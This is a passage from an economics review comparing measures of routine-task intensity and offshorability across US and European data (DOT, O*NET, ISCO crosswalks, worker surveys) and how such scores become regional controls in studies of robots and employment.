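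For men in the 1990s, the offshorability result comes from face-to-face contact and on-site work, the two features that Autor and Dorn kept, and decision-making contributes almost nothing. For women in the same period, offshorability had little effect on the gap because pay in jobs without face-to-face contact widened it and pay in off-site jobs narrowed it by nearly the same amount. Averaging the two scores would conceal these opposing effects.

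Firpo and colleagues found a larger role for offshorability among men after 2000, but much of it came from the decision-making measure and shrank when they grouped the measures differently. Their evidence is also indirect, because they observed pay in offshorable occupations, not whether employers had moved any jobs.

### Using the geography of jobs

Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, use the geographic concentration of jobs, rather than ratings, to identify services that could be offshored. Hairdressing jobs are spread across towns in line with demand, while insurance jobs cluster in a few cities, such as Hartford, that sell to the rest of the country. If customers already buy a service from another city, they could in principle buy it from another country.

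Jensen and Kletzer measure this clustering with a version of the Gini coefficient, calculated from the 2000 census:

G = |1 − Σ (Y_(i−1) + Y_i) × (D_i − D_(i−1))|

The regions run from the smallest share of the occupation's jobs to the largest. Y_i is the share of jobs in all regions up to and including region i, and D_i is their share of demand. If two regions each have half the demand, G is 0.05 when they have 45 and 55 per cent of the jobs, and 0.40 when they have 10 and 90 per cent. Jensen and Kletzer treat an occupation as tradable if G is at least 0.1.

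Using geographic concentration to identify tradable work produces errors in both directions. Casino workers count as tradable because they cluster where gambling is legal, but their jobs cannot leave the casino. Data entry keyers count as non-tradable because offices all over the country employ them, although they are at the top of Blinder's list of offshorable occupations. The method detects work that firms have gathered in one place, and they had no strong reason to gather data entry in one American city.

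Jensen and Kletzer built a second index from eleven O*NET ratings. It adds points for handling information and using computers, and subtracts points for personal contact, decision-making, creative thinking and inspecting equipment. Data entry keyers come 7th out of 457 service occupations and barbers come last. When they sorted occupations into three classes on each measure, 41 per cent fell into the same class on both. About 33 per cent would match by chance, because the O*NET index divides the occupations into equal thirds.

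An offshorability index that includes the information and computer ratings would be a poor control variable because it would absorb some of the effects of office computing and education. Firpo and colleagues use nearly the same ratings to measure exposure to technology. An occupation's rank on Jensen and Kletzer's index has a correlation of 0.31 with its share of graduates, while the correlation between offshorability and education is only 0.08 on Blinder's index.

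### The disagreement over factory work

The methods disagree most sharply about factory workers, whose classification matters a great deal in a study of robots.

| Method | Result for production workers |
|---|---|
| Blinder's judgement | Offshorable: a standard manufacturing job scores 68 |
| Blinder and Krueger's coders | 80.7 per cent of jobs offshorable |
| Workers' answers to the direct question | 13.5 per cent offshorable |
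| Inferred from workers' other answers | 27.6 per cent offshorable |
| Firpo and colleagues, on-site work | None in the quarter of jobs least tied to a site |
| Firpo and colleagues, face-to-face contact | 79 per cent of men and 91 per cent of women in the quarter with least contact |
| Jensen and Kletzer's geographic method | 80 per cent in non-tradable occupations |

The workers probably thought the question was about whether they themselves had to be present. A machine operator has to be with the machine, so most said they could not work remotely. Blinder and Krueger's coders followed instructions to treat assembling a product as a sign of an offshorable job, because the whole factory could be abroad. Factories have been moving abroad for a long time, which supports the coders' approach.

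The O*NET on-site score has the same flaw as the workers' answers, because it records that operators handle objects and control machines but not whether the machines have to be in the United States. The geographic method fails because machine operators and assemblers work in so many different industries that their occupations are spread across the country, even though many manufacturing industries are clustered.

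Autor and Dorn average two scores, so factory workers' lack of customer contact raises their offshorability score while their on-site work lowers it. The average is probably a better measure of a region's exposure to office offshoring than to factory offshoring. A robot study that uses only this average to control for offshoring may still confuse the effect of robots with that of factories moving to Mexico or China.

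### Jobs that could move and jobs that did

All of these scores describe potential offshoring. To measure actual offshoring, economists often use the share of an industry's inputs that come from abroad, as Feenstra and Hanson explain in *Global Production Sharing and Inequality* (2003). Trade statistics show how much steel a country imports but not which industries buy it, so Feenstra and Hanson assume that imports make up the same share of steel purchases in every industry as in the whole economy. If imports supply 20 per cent of the steel used in the United States, a carmaker that buys $100 million of steel counts as importing $20 million of it. Adding up these estimated imports across all inputs and dividing by total spending on inputs gives the industry's score.

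This measure captures something firms did, but it describes industries rather than occupations and suits goods better than services. It also misses firms that close their American plants and import the finished product.

In a regression, an offshorability score from the start of the period is a proxy for a region's exposure, meaning how many of its jobs would be at risk if moving work abroad became cheaper. Like a routine score, it does not show what employers went on to do. Growth in imported inputs is a proxy for offshoring itself, but firms choose how much to import and sometimes decide this together with whether to buy robots.

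Broecke cites a study by Stapleton and Webb, which found that firms with no history of offshoring offshored more after adopting robots, while firms that had offshored before did less of it. If robots change how much a firm imports, a regression that holds imports fixed removes part of the robots' effect. The offshorability score from the start of the period is therefore the safer main control, and imported inputs are more useful as an additional check.

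Neither measure necessarily goes with falling employment, so whether offshorable regions lost jobs has to be tested with data. Broecke reports an OECD estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the share of imported manufactured inputs cut employment in the industry by 0.15 per cent. But cheaper inputs also let firms expand, and most studies find a modest effect on total employment. Jensen and Kletzer add that the United States is strong in highly skilled services, so easier trade could bring some of that work there.

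### Remote work and face-to-face ratings

O*NET contact ratings describe how people currently do a job, not whether they have to do it that way. The difference already mattered in 2008, when 34 per cent of jobs with no face-to-face contact outside the workplace were offshorable on Blinder and Krueger's inferred measure, compared with 26 per cent of jobs with at least some contact. Night cleaners, for example, may meet nobody but still have to be in the building, while some people who meet clients could serve them by telephone.

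The pandemic probably weakened the link further. Broecke cites estimates that Americans worked 28 per cent of their paid days from home in June 2023, about four times the share in 2019. The O*NET ratings that Firpo and colleagues used predate this change, so they would give a high contact score to consultants who used to visit clients and now speak to them by video.

Work that can be done from home is often not offshored. Broecke describes research by Brinatti and colleagues on a large online job platform where all the work is remote. Less than a third of the grant-writing jobs and 24 per cent of the corporate law jobs were done by someone in a different country from the employer. In a May 2022 survey, 8 per cent of employers who had expanded home working said they had moved more jobs abroad as a result. Language, local knowledge, data protection and employment law all limit offshoring, and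 the contact ratings measure none of these.

Now that video calls are common, face-to-face ratings are a poorer guide to which office and professional jobs can't be offshored. On-site ratings have held up better for services, since roofers and cleaners still have to go to the building. The older ratings are reasonable for a study of the 1990s and early 2000s, because they describe work before video calls became common. A study of the 2020s needs a measure of whether the contact has to be in person. Blinder and Krueger's coders could judge this from ordinary job descriptions, which the Census Bureau already collects in its monthly labour force survey.

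## Scoring occupations outside the United States and from newer task data

The DOT and O*NET rate American jobs under American codes, while labour force surveys in Europe and many other places use the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). Researchers with ISCO data can apply the American scores using a crosswalk, a table that matches the codes of one classification to those of another. They can also build new scores from ISCO's own job descriptions or from surveys of workers. A crosswalk keeps the old ratings and adds matching errors. The newer sources avoid both problems, but several of them measure something other than work that follows explicit rules.

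### Carrying American scores into ISCO

The most widely copied conversion comes from Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, a study of employment in 16 Western European countries. They started with the DOT-based RTI scores for US census occupations and converted the census codes into the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which US government agencies use. They then converted the SOC codes into the 2008 edition of ISCO (ISCO-08), and those into the 1988 edition (ISCO-88), which their European data used. They converted German records separately, from an old German classification to a newer one, then to ISCO-08 and ISCO-88.

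At any link in such a chain, one code may match several others. Suppose an ISCO group covers two US occupations. Occupation A has an RTI of 2.0 and 300,000 workers, all in this group. Occupation B has an RTI of −0.5 and 200,000 workers, and the crosswalk lists it under this group and one other. A simple average of the two codes gives the group a score of 0.75. Weighting by employment and putting half of B's workers in each group gives (300 × 2.0 − 100 × 0.5) ÷ 400 = 1.38. If all of B's workers belong in this group, the score is 1.00. The crosswalk does not show which score is right. The employment weights are also usually American, so a country with a different mix of jobs within the group still gets the American average.

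The order of averaging and applying the formula also matters, because RTI uses logarithms. If a group contains equal numbers of the invented clerks (7 for routine tasks, 1 for manual, 2 for abstract) and drivers (2, 6 and 1.5) from the discussion of the RTI formula, the average of their RTI scores is −0.13. Averaging each of the three task scores first and then applying the formula gives −0.31.

Mahutga, Curran and Roberts (2018), in *Job tasks and the comparative structure of income and employment*, scored occupations in 23 countries whose surveys used national classifications, in which one code can cover several ISCO groups. If at least 80 per cent of the job titles under a national code belonged to one ISCO group, they gave the code that group's score. Otherwise they averaged the scores of all the groups it covered, weighted by each group's share of the titles. The weights don't reflect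 how many workers hold each title, so a rare job counts as much as a common one, but only 16.5 per cent of the people in their data have an averaged score. Including the countries that already used ISCO, they could score workers in 38 countries between 1974 and 2013.

To check their matches, they used Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands and Spain, which switched between national codes and ISCO during the period. They compared each occupation's relative pay in a year they had recoded with its relative pay in a nearby year that the country had reported in ISCO. Only three of 111 comparisons differed significantly, one of them for corporate managers in Spain. But the test could miss large errors. The standard errors for Hungary in 1991 are about 0.7, so a difference in relative pay had to reach about 1.3 to count as significant. For comparison, the relative pay of Spain's corporate managers was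 1.9. The test also compares only pay, which can be similar in occupations with very different tasks.

### What two digits hide

ISCO-08 has 436 four-digit occupation groups, which combine into 130 three-digit, 43 two-digit and 10 one-digit groups. Public survey files often give only the two-digit code. Goos and colleagues used 21 of the 26 two-digit groups they had from ISCO-88, leaving out legislators, teachers and farm workers because the data were incomplete or unreliable.

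Such broad groups combine jobs that computers affect in different ways. One contains cleaners, domestic helpers, doorkeepers, porters, security guards and refuse collectors. Another contains computer programmers, whose work a firm can easily send abroad, and civil engineers, who have to visit the site. A region full of programmers therefore gets the same offshorability score as one full of civil engineers.

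Broad groups also limit what a regression can show. The main regressions of Goos and colleagues have 44,062 observations but only 21 different RTI scores, so an error in the score of one large group can noticeably change the result.

### Routineness against offshorability in 16 countries

Goos and colleagues measured weekly hours worked by occupation, industry, country and year from 1993 to 2010, using the European Union Labour Force Survey for every country except Germany, where they used social security records. In seven countries, a break in the data made an occupation's employment jump in a single year. Goos and colleagues removed the jump by applying the growth rates from after the break to the level before it.

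They took offshorability from the ratings by Blinder and Krueger's coders, and rescaled both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the 21 groups. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest scores.

| ISCO-88 group | RTI | Offshorability |
|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.24 | 0.40 |
| Precision, handicraft and printing workers | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| Customer service clerks | 1.41 | −0.25 |
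| Machine operators and assemblers | 0.49 | 2.35 |
| Stationary plant operators | 0.32 | 1.59 |
| Personal and protective service workers | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Life science and health professionals | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Drivers and mobile plant operators | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| Managers of small enterprises | −1.52 | −0.63 |

Machine operators and assemblers are the most offshorable group but have an RTI only half a standard deviation above the mean, because the formula subtracts their physical work. Across all 21 groups, the correlation between the two scores is 0.46.

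One version of their regression, with the effect of industry output set to 1, is:

ln H = a(RTI × t) + b(OFF × t) + c ln W + d ln C + ln Y + fixed effects

H is hours worked in an occupation within an industry, t is time in years, OFF is offshorability, W is the occupation's wage, and C and Y are the industry's costs and output. The fixed effects remove permanent differences between occupation-industry pairs and changes common to all pairs in a given year. The coefficient a is how much faster hours grew or shrank each year in an occupation with RTI one standard deviation higher.

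The estimate of a is −1.07 per cent a year (standard error 0.16), which adds up to about 17 per cent fewer hours over 17 years at the same wages, industry costs and output. The estimate of b is +0.17 per cent (standard error 0.19), so offshorability had no detectable effect once RTI was in the regression. When Goos and colleagues left out both RTI and wages, the estimate for offshorability was −0.40 per cent a year and statistically significant. Part of the apparent effect of offshoring in that regression is therefore the decline of routine work.

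The regression holds industry output fixed, but automation can also change output. In an earlier version of the study, Goos and colleagues (2011) use Paul Krugman's example of a new machine that halves the labour needed to make hamburger patties. Hamburgers become cheaper and people buy more of them, so bun bakers gain jobs although their own work has not changed. The 2014 study includes this effect using an estimate that a 1 per cent fall in an industry's relative price raises its output by 0.42 per cent.

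Goos and colleagues then used each score alone to predict how the structure of employment would change.

| Group of occupations | Actual change in share of hours (percentage points) | Predicted from RTI | Predicted from offshorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 highest-paid | +5.62 | +4.46 | +0.33 |
| 9 middle-paid | −9.27 | −6.84 | −2.59 |
| 4 lowest-paid | +3.65 | +2.38 | +2.26 |

RTI predicts most of the decline in the middle group of occupations but is less accurate for individual ones. It predicts a gain of 1.33 points for drivers, who lost 0.48, and a loss of 3.63 points for office clerks, who lost 2.06. Offshorability predicts only about a fifth of the clerks' decline (0.44 points) but slightly more than the whole decline of machine operators and assemblers. This is a particular reason to include offshorability in a study of factory robots in Europe, even though its average effect across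 all occupations is close to zero.

The estimated effect of RTI also varied by region, from about −1.3 per cent a year in the Nordic countries, Britain and Ireland to −1.0 in southern Europe and −0.5 in a central group that included Germany and France. Goos and colleagues see only limited evidence that the regions really differ, though the gap between the central group and the average is significant at the 5 per cent level.

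Mahutga and colleagues applied the same scores to a wider set of countries and found that hours in routine and offshorable occupations fell only in the rich ones. In poorer countries, pay in offshorable occupations rose, which makes sense because those countries receive the work that rich countries send away. A high offshorability score can therefore predict growth in one country and decline in another. Europe contains both kinds of country. For example, the offshoring data of Goos and colleagues include an Austrian seatbelt factory whose production moved to the Czech Republic and Poland.

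### Newer ratings and the text of ISCO

O*NET has newer ratings than the DOT, but economists have no agreed way to choose among its hundreds of scales. Mihaylov and Tijdens (2019) remark in *Measuring the Routine and Non-Routine Task Content...* that there are nearly as many ways of measuring routine work with O*NET as there are papers using it. In the best-known approach, Acemoglu and Autor's, the routine cognitive score sums the importance of repeating the same tasks, the importance of being exact or accurate, and how far the job is structured in advance. The routine manual score sums ratings for working at the speed of a machine, controlling machines and making repetitive motions.

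David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) uses a simpler score, the average of two O*NET questions on how automated the job is and how important it is to repeat the same physical or mental activities. The automation question is awkward for a control variable because it records what employers have already done. A clerical job that a firm has computerised scores higher than an identical job it is about to computerise, although only the second is still exposed.

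Mihaylov and Tijdens avoid both the choice of scales and the crosswalk by using the 3,264 tasks that ISCO-08 lists for its four-digit occupations, an average of 7.6 per occupation. They classed a task as routine if any kind of computer technology, from office software to industrial machinery, could take it over, and as non-routine otherwise. They then separated cognitive from manual tasks, divided the non-routine cognitive tasks into analytic and interactive ones, and calculated the share of each type in each occupation.

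As expected, routine cognitive tasks are most common among clerks and routine manual tasks among machine operators. At least 70 per cent of tasks are routine in 16 per cent of the occupations, which employ roughly 11 per cent of Dutch workers. Reclassifying a single task in an average occupation moves its routine share by about 13 percentage points, so one doubtful decision can change a score considerably. Mihaylov and Tijdens judged tasks by what computers could do when they wrote. For example, they class translating written works as routine, which few people would have done in 1990, so their scores suit the 2010s better than earlier decades.

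In *Generative AI and Jobs*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 score ISCO-08 tasks for how far generative AI could do them. These scores measure exposure to generative AI, not routineness, but the same procedure could cheaply produce routine scores for thousands of tasks at the four-digit level. Researchers would need to compare a sample of the model's ratings with people's ratings, and reword the request to see whether the ratings change. A harder problem to fix is that a model's recent training text includes information about which jobs computers replaced. The model may give a typist's work in 1980 a high routine score because typists later disappeared, and the control would then contain the outcome that the study is trying to explain.

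### Asking workers what they do

Surveys of workers can show differences between people in the same occupation, which expert ratings cannot. The longest series, from Germany, began in 1979 and had six waves by 2012, each with 20,000 to 35,000 respondents. However, according to Mihaylov and Tijdens, the number of work activities it asked about fell from 121 in the first wave to 20 in the last, so changes in its results over time partly reflect changes in the questionnaire.

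The main source for comparing countries is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which covers more than 40 countries. It has no question about following explicit rules. Mihaylov and Tijdens describe an index by Marcolin, Miroudot and Squicciarini that measures routine work by how little freedom workers have to plan and organise their work and to change the order or manner of their tasks. This index is highest for elementary occupations such as cleaning, whereas the group that includes cleaners is almost exactly average, at 0.03, on the DOT-based RTI of Goos and colleagues.

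In the working paper *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019), Piotr Lewandowski and co-authors combine PIAAC with similar surveys from developing countries and Chinese cities, covering 47 countries. They find that workers in the same occupation do more routine work in poorer countries. They attribute the differences between countries mainly to technology and the supply of skills, though globalisation contributes the most among workers in low-skilled occupations.

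Goos and colleagues defended using one set of scores everywhere by showing that European countries rank occupations similarly by pay. The lowest rank correlation between any two countries is 0.79, for Denmark and Portugal. Lewandowski and co-authors' finding shows why similar pay rankings are not enough. A clerk in a poorer country may outrank the best-paid manual worker, as in a rich country, and still spend more of the day copying figures than a clerk in the rich country does. The problem is smaller in a study of regions within one country, because the comparison between regions does not change if every occupation is more routine than its American counterpart by the same amount. Only occupations with an unusually large or small gap distort the comparison.

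As with Deming's question on automation, however, the survey answers depend on the technology employers have already installed, so they are less suitable as baseline controls.

### How far the measures agree

Biagi and Sebastian Lago, in *How can we operationalized the task approach?*, compared task scores from O*NET, PIAAC, Blinder and Krueger's US survey and the European Working Conditions Survey. They calculated averages for 26 European countries and correlated the results.

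| Type of task | Correlations among O*NET, PIAAC and the US survey | Correlations of the European Working Conditions Survey with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Manual | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Routine | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.15 to 0.36 |

Even the first three sources agree only moderately on routine work, though they agree more closely on the other types. Hungary is among the five least routine countries according to the European Working Conditions Survey and among the five most routine according to each of the other three sources. Norway and the Netherlands, by contrast, are among the five countries with the lowest overall RTI on all four. The disagreement comes at least partly from the questions used. The European survey's questions cover dealing with people and tasks that last under ten minutes, while the PIAAC score uses questions about learning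 on the job and control over working hours. Biagi and Sebastian Lago, however, could not tell whether the samples or the choice of questions caused the differences.

A regional control depends more on whether the scores rank occupations alike, which correlations between country averages do not show. Across occupations, Mihaylov and Tijdens found moderate to strong positive correlations between their scores and three others, including Acemoglu and Autor's. The measures disagree most clearly about elementary workers. Mihaylov and Tijdens treat their work as mainly non-routine manual, while the PIAAC index based on freedom at work ranks them as the most routine.

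For offshorability, Goos and colleagues could compare the scores with actual events. They collected 460 news reports of European companies moving work abroad between 2002 and 2008, identified the affected occupations in 415 of them, and counted the cases in each ISCO group. The number of cases had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings by Blinder and Krueger's coders, 0.57 with Firpo and colleagues' measure of jobs without face-to-face contact, and −0.34 with Firpo and colleagues' measure of jobs not tied to a site. Goos and colleagues suggest that work tied to a site can still go abroad if the whole site moves.

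These figures cast doubt on the standard regional control, which averages the face-to-face and on-site scores. Across the 21 groups, those two scores have a correlation of −0.61, so they partly cancel out, and an equal average of them would have a correlation of only about 0.26 with the reported cases. The evidence is rough, since there are only 21 groups and larger occupations appear in more news reports, but it favours the coders' ratings for European data.

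### Codifiable or only repetitive

The disagreement over elementary workers reflects different meanings of "routine". Many survey questions cover whether work is repetitive, monotonous or closely supervised, not whether it is codifiable, meaning someone could write down its rules. Work is often both repetitive and codifiable, but mopping floors is repetitive without being codifiable, and calculating tax on an unusual inheritance is codifiable even if an accountant does it only once in a career.

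Sociologists have used the distinction to question the whole account of routine work and job polarisation. Fernández Macías and Hurley, who score jobs mainly by repetition and monotony, found that between 1995 and 2007 routine content explained which higher-paid occupations grew about as well as cognitive content did, but with the opposite sign. On this evidence, a routine score adds little to a measure of skill. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, goes further and argues that the most routine jobs are the least skilled, and that jobs in Western Europe have grown mostly at the top, with no general growth at the bottom.

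One reply is that such scores measure the wrong property. Mihaylov and Tijdens suggest, for example, that the PIAAC index based on freedom at work partly measures skill, because it is strongly linked to low skill. A second reply is that the DOT-based score predicts the changes in European employment that Goos and colleagues observed, including most of the decline in middle-wage jobs. But this does not fully answer the critics, because neither of the DOT's routine items measures whether a job follows rules, and the score may predict falling employment for reasons other than computers. Evidence that it predicts computer use in Europe would be more convincing.

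Whether "routine" means codifiable or standardised can reverse a trend. Biagi and Sebastian Lago found that routine content rose in 16 EU countries and fell in 9 between 2005 and 2015, mostly because of changes within occupations. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, which combines several international surveys, has the same contrast in its title. Computers may well remove codifiable jobs while making the remaining ones more standardised, so both trends could be real. The codifiable meaning is the relevant one for a control variable, which is meant to measure how much work computers could take over.

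The table compares the sources for that purpose.

| Data source | Unit scored | Countries | Years | Suitability as a control for computerisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT-based RTI, converted by Goos and colleagues | 21 two-digit ISCO-88 groups | 16 in Western Europe | 1993–2010 | Good for office computing in this period, but coarse |
| The same scores, extended by Mahutga and colleagues | Two-digit ISCO-88 groups, with averages for mixed codes | 38 | 1974–2013 | Reasonable in rich countries, doubtful in poorer ones |
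| O*NET, Acemoglu and Autor's items | US occupations, with a crosswalk for other countries | United States | From 1998 | Reasonable for the 2000s, if the ratings predate the period studied |
| O*NET, Deming's two questions | US occupations, with a crosswalk for other countries | United States | From 1998 | Weaker, since one question records past automation |
| ISCO-08 task text, Mihaylov and Tijdens | 427 four-digit occupations | Any that use ISCO-08 | Descriptions from 2008, judged in 2019 | Good for the 2010s where four-digit codes are available |
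| German employment surveys | Individual workers | Germany | 1979–2012 | Good if the study uses an early wave and questions that stayed the same |
| PIAAC and similar surveys | Individual workers | 47 in Lewandowski and co-authors' data | 2010s | Useful as a check on US scores, but affected by technology already in use |
| European Working Conditions Survey | Individual workers | 26 in Biagi and Sebastian Lago | 2005–2015 | Poor, since the questions mostly concern repetition and contact with people |
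| Language-model ratings | Single tasks | Any with task descriptions | Ratings from 2023 | Untested for past computerisation, with a risk of hindsight |

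## Turning occupation scores into regional measures

A regression that compares regions needs one number per region for each control. To get it from occupation scores, economists either calculate the share of a region's workers in high-scoring occupations or average the scores of all its workers. Since Autor and Dorn, US studies have usually used the share for RTI and the average for offshorability.

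### The routine employment share

Autor and Dorn label as routine the occupations that employed the highest-scoring third of US workers in 1980. A commuting zone's routine employment share (RSH) is the fraction of its workers in those occupations. Autor and colleagues, in their comparison of trade and technology, write it as:

RSH_jt = Σ_k (L_jkt × 1[RTI_k > RTI_P66]) ÷ Σ_k L_jkt

L_jkt is the number of workers in occupation k in zone j at time t, and RTI_P66 is the score that separates the top third of workers from the rest. The square bracket equals 1 for a routine occupation and 0 for any other. A zone with 50,000 workers, 17,000 of them in routine occupations, has a routine employment share of 0.34.

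The routine-intensive label covers a third of US workers by definition, so the average share in 1980 was 0.33. Commuting zones differed little from that average. Autor and Dorn report a share of 0.294 at the 20th percentile and 0.365 at the 80th, a gap of 7.1 percentage points.

A regression coefficient usually gives the effect of raising a variable by 1, which for the routine share means going from no routine workers to only routine workers. Real zones fall within a narrow range, far from either extreme, so it makes more sense to multiply the coefficient by the gap between two of them. For example, the zones at the 20th and 80th percentiles differ by about 7 percentage points. If each extra point of routine work went with a fall of 0.2 points in the employment rate, the rate would fall about 1.4 points more in the zone at the 80th percentile.

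A narrow range also makes small measurement errors matter more. Suppose the true shares have a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2. The true variance is 16 and the error variance is 4, so controlling for the measured share leaves a fifth of the variation in true exposure uncontrolled. If state fixed effects and other controls absorb half of the true variance and none of the error, the uncontrolled part rises to a third of the remaining true variance. The estimate for robots can still include the effect of office software from that uncontrolled part.

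Some of the error arises because public census files place people in areas called PUMAs, whose borders often cut across counties. Where a PUMA overlaps several counties, Autor and colleagues assume that each resident's chance of living in a given county equals that county's share of the PUMA's population. If 60 per cent of a PUMA's people live in one commuting zone and 40 per cent in another, every clerk there counts as 0.6 of a clerk in the first zone and 0.4 in the second, even if all the clerks live in the first. This makes neighbouring zones look more alike than they are.

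### Average offshorability

For offshorability, Autor and Dorn average the scores of all the jobs in a zone, weighting each occupation by its share of local employment. They then rescale the averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in 1980:

OFF_jt = (Σ_k s_jkt × OFF_k − m) ÷ d

Here s_jkt is occupation k's share of the zone's workers, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the zone averages in 1980. A zone whose workers are half call-centre operators and half machine operators, with the invented scores of −91.5 and −162.5 from the section on offshorability, has an average of −127. If m were −130 and d were 6, the zone would score 0.5, or half a standard deviation above the average zone of 1980.

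Because of the rescaling, the coefficient on the routine share is per percentage point of workers, while the coefficient on offshorability is per standard deviation across zones. If the routine shares are roughly normally distributed, the percentiles above imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, so multiplying the routine coefficient by about 4 makes the two comparable.

### When the share and the mean disagree

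Economists don't have to use a share for one index and a mean for the other, and the choice can reverse the ranking of regions. The example below uses invented RTI scores: 1.25 for clerks, 0.60 for assemblers, 0.40 for sales staff, −0.69 for managers and −1.50 for drivers. Occupations scoring above 0.5 count as routine.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30% clerks, 40% drivers, 30% managers | 20% assemblers, 60% sales staff, 20% managers |
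| Share above the cut-off of 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mean RTI | −0.43 | 0.22 |
| Share if the cut-off were 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Share if the cut-off were 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 |

Region A has more routine work than Region B when measured by the share of workers in occupations that reach the cut-off, but much less when measured by the mean score. Region A's drivers lower its mean, although they don't affect how many of the clerks' jobs software could take over. Region B's sales staff raise its mean, but they score just below the cut-off, so they aren't counted in the share.

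The share uses only the order of the scores, which is the more trustworthy part of RTI. But the reversal remains even without the doubtful distances between scores. If the five occupations are ranked from 1 for drivers to 5 for clerks, region B still has the higher average rank, at 3.0 against 2.5.

The better choice depends on how computers affect work. If they eliminate the most routine jobs and leave others alone, the share is the right measure and region A is more exposed. If they take over part of every job in proportion to its routine content, the mean is the better measure. Autor and Dorn's account of clerical and production jobs disappearing from the middle of the pay scale fits the share better. A weakness of using the mean for offshorability is that it depends on the distances between scores, which partly reflect Firpo and colleagues' arbitrary weights.

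### Cut-off, year and weights

The last two rows of the table show that a small change in the cut-off can move region B's share from zero to four-fifths. Real regions contain hundreds of occupations, so the jumps are smaller, but a small change can still move a large occupation near the cut-off entirely in or out of the share.

Researchers can test whether their results depend on the cut-off by trying several. Altindag, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry*, studied whether zones with more routine work saw more new businesses. They counted occupations above the 66th percentile of routine intensity as routine, and found that each extra percentage point of routine employment in 2005 went with 27.8 more business applications per 100,000 residents between 2005 and 2019. The figure was 31.7 with the cut-off at the 50th percentile,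 30.6 at the 75th and 57.3 at the 90th. The estimate at the 90th percentile is probably higher largely because an extra percentage point is a much bigger difference between zones when few occupations count as routine.

Autor and colleagues fix the list of routine occupations in 1980 but count each zone's workers in those occupations at the start of every decade. If they redrew the list each decade to capture the top third of workers by routine intensity, the national share would stay at 0.33 and the measure would not show the decline of routine work. The date of the local count is harder to choose. For a study of robots that begins in 1990, a count from 1980 may be out of date, while a later count may already reflect the effects of computers.

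The offshorability score also depends on two dates: the year in which a zone's jobs are measured and the year used to standardize the score. If the mean m and standard deviation d are fixed at their 1980 values, a zone's score in 2000 shows how offshorable its jobs were in 2000 compared with those of the average zone in 1980.

Researchers choose weights at several stages. The top third of the routine task intensity ranking can mean a third of workers or a third of occupations, and the two differ when routine occupations are larger or smaller than average. Within a commuting zone, researchers can count people or hours. Counting people gives a part-time shop assistant the same weight as a full-time machinist, which raises the measured share of occupations with many part-timers.

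Most studies also weight zones by population in the regression. Without weights, a rural zone with a few thousand workers would count as much as Los Angeles, even though its routine share is much less reliable. A 5 per cent census sample includes about 200 people from a zone of 4,000 workers, so the sampling error in that zone's routine share is about 3.3 percentage points, almost as large as the real differences between zones.

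### Which routine work the share counts

The occupation score used to compute the share matters more than any of these settings. Altindag and colleagues computed the share from Deming's O*NET score for automation and repetition, then correlated it across commuting zones in 2005 with shares based on other scores.

| Regional share based on | Correlation with the share based on Deming's score |
|---|---|
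| Importance of repeating the same tasks | 0.85 |
| Routine cognitive tasks | 0.71 |
| Degree of automation | 0.59 |
| Routine manual tasks | −0.29 |

The share is therefore lower, on average, where routine manual work is more common, partly because a zone that employs many people in factories has fewer left to employ in offices. The measure suited Altindag and colleagues, who were interested in firms contracting out administrative work. In a study of factory robots, however, it would control for differences in routine office work but do little to control for those in routine factory work. A reader who saw only "routine employment share" in a list of controls could not tell which kind of routine work it measured.

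One remedy is to use separate shares for routine cognitive and routine manual occupations, as Altindag and colleagues did. In their estimates, a one-point increase in the routine cognitive share was associated with 43.1 more business applications per 100,000 residents, while the estimate for the routine manual share was −5.9 and not distinguishable from zero. The single share had combined two kinds of work with very different outcomes. Their method may not fully separate the two, however, because they built the instrument for the manual share from the DOT's manual score, which rates physical coordination rather than routine work.

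### Predicting the share from the industries of 1950

Even a share measured at the start of a decade can reflect passing local conditions. A zone whose insurers were booming in 1980 would have had unusually many clerks that year, and the end of the boom would have cut employment whether or not anyone bought computers. Autor and Dorn therefore use an instrument that predicts each zone's routine share from its industries in 1950, three decades before computers spread quickly. Autor and colleagues give the same formula:

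Predicted RSH_j = Σ_i E_ij,1950 × R_i,−j,1950

E_ij,1950 is the share of zone j's workers who were in industry i in 1950. R_i,−j,1950 is the share of that industry's workers in all other states who held routine occupations. Suppose a zone had 10 per cent of its workers in insurance, 30 per cent in textiles and 60 per cent in farming, and the routine shares of those industries elsewhere were 60, 45 and 5 per cent. The zone's predicted routine share is 0.06 + 0.135 + 0.03 = 0.225. The calculation leaves out the zone's own state so that local routine employment is not used to predict itself.

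The prediction isolates the lasting part of a zone's specialisation, but its link to the zone's actual share weakens as industries move and change. A first-stage regression estimates how much the actual share rises with the predicted one. By 2000, Autor and Dorn's first-stage coefficient had fallen to 0.27, so a zone whose predicted share was 10 percentage points higher than another's had an actual share only 2.7 points higher on average.

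The decline matters because an instrumental-variable estimate divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by the first-stage coefficient. Suppose the industries of 1950 also affect employment today in another way, perhaps because old mill towns have fewer graduates, and that this effect is 0.1 for each point of predicted share. The estimate would be wrong by 0.11 with a first-stage coefficient of 0.9, and by 0.37 with a coefficient of 0.27.

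An instrument's statistical strength depends on how precisely the first stage is estimated, so an instrument with a small coefficient isn't necessarily weak. Economists usually measure this strength with the F-statistic and often worry when it is below 10. For the share in 2005, Altindag and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.94 and an F-statistic of 81.8 from an instrument based on industries in 1990. Using 1980 industries instead lowered the coefficient to 0.71 but raised the F-statistic to 91.7. Their main estimate rose from 27.8 to 34.2 business applications.

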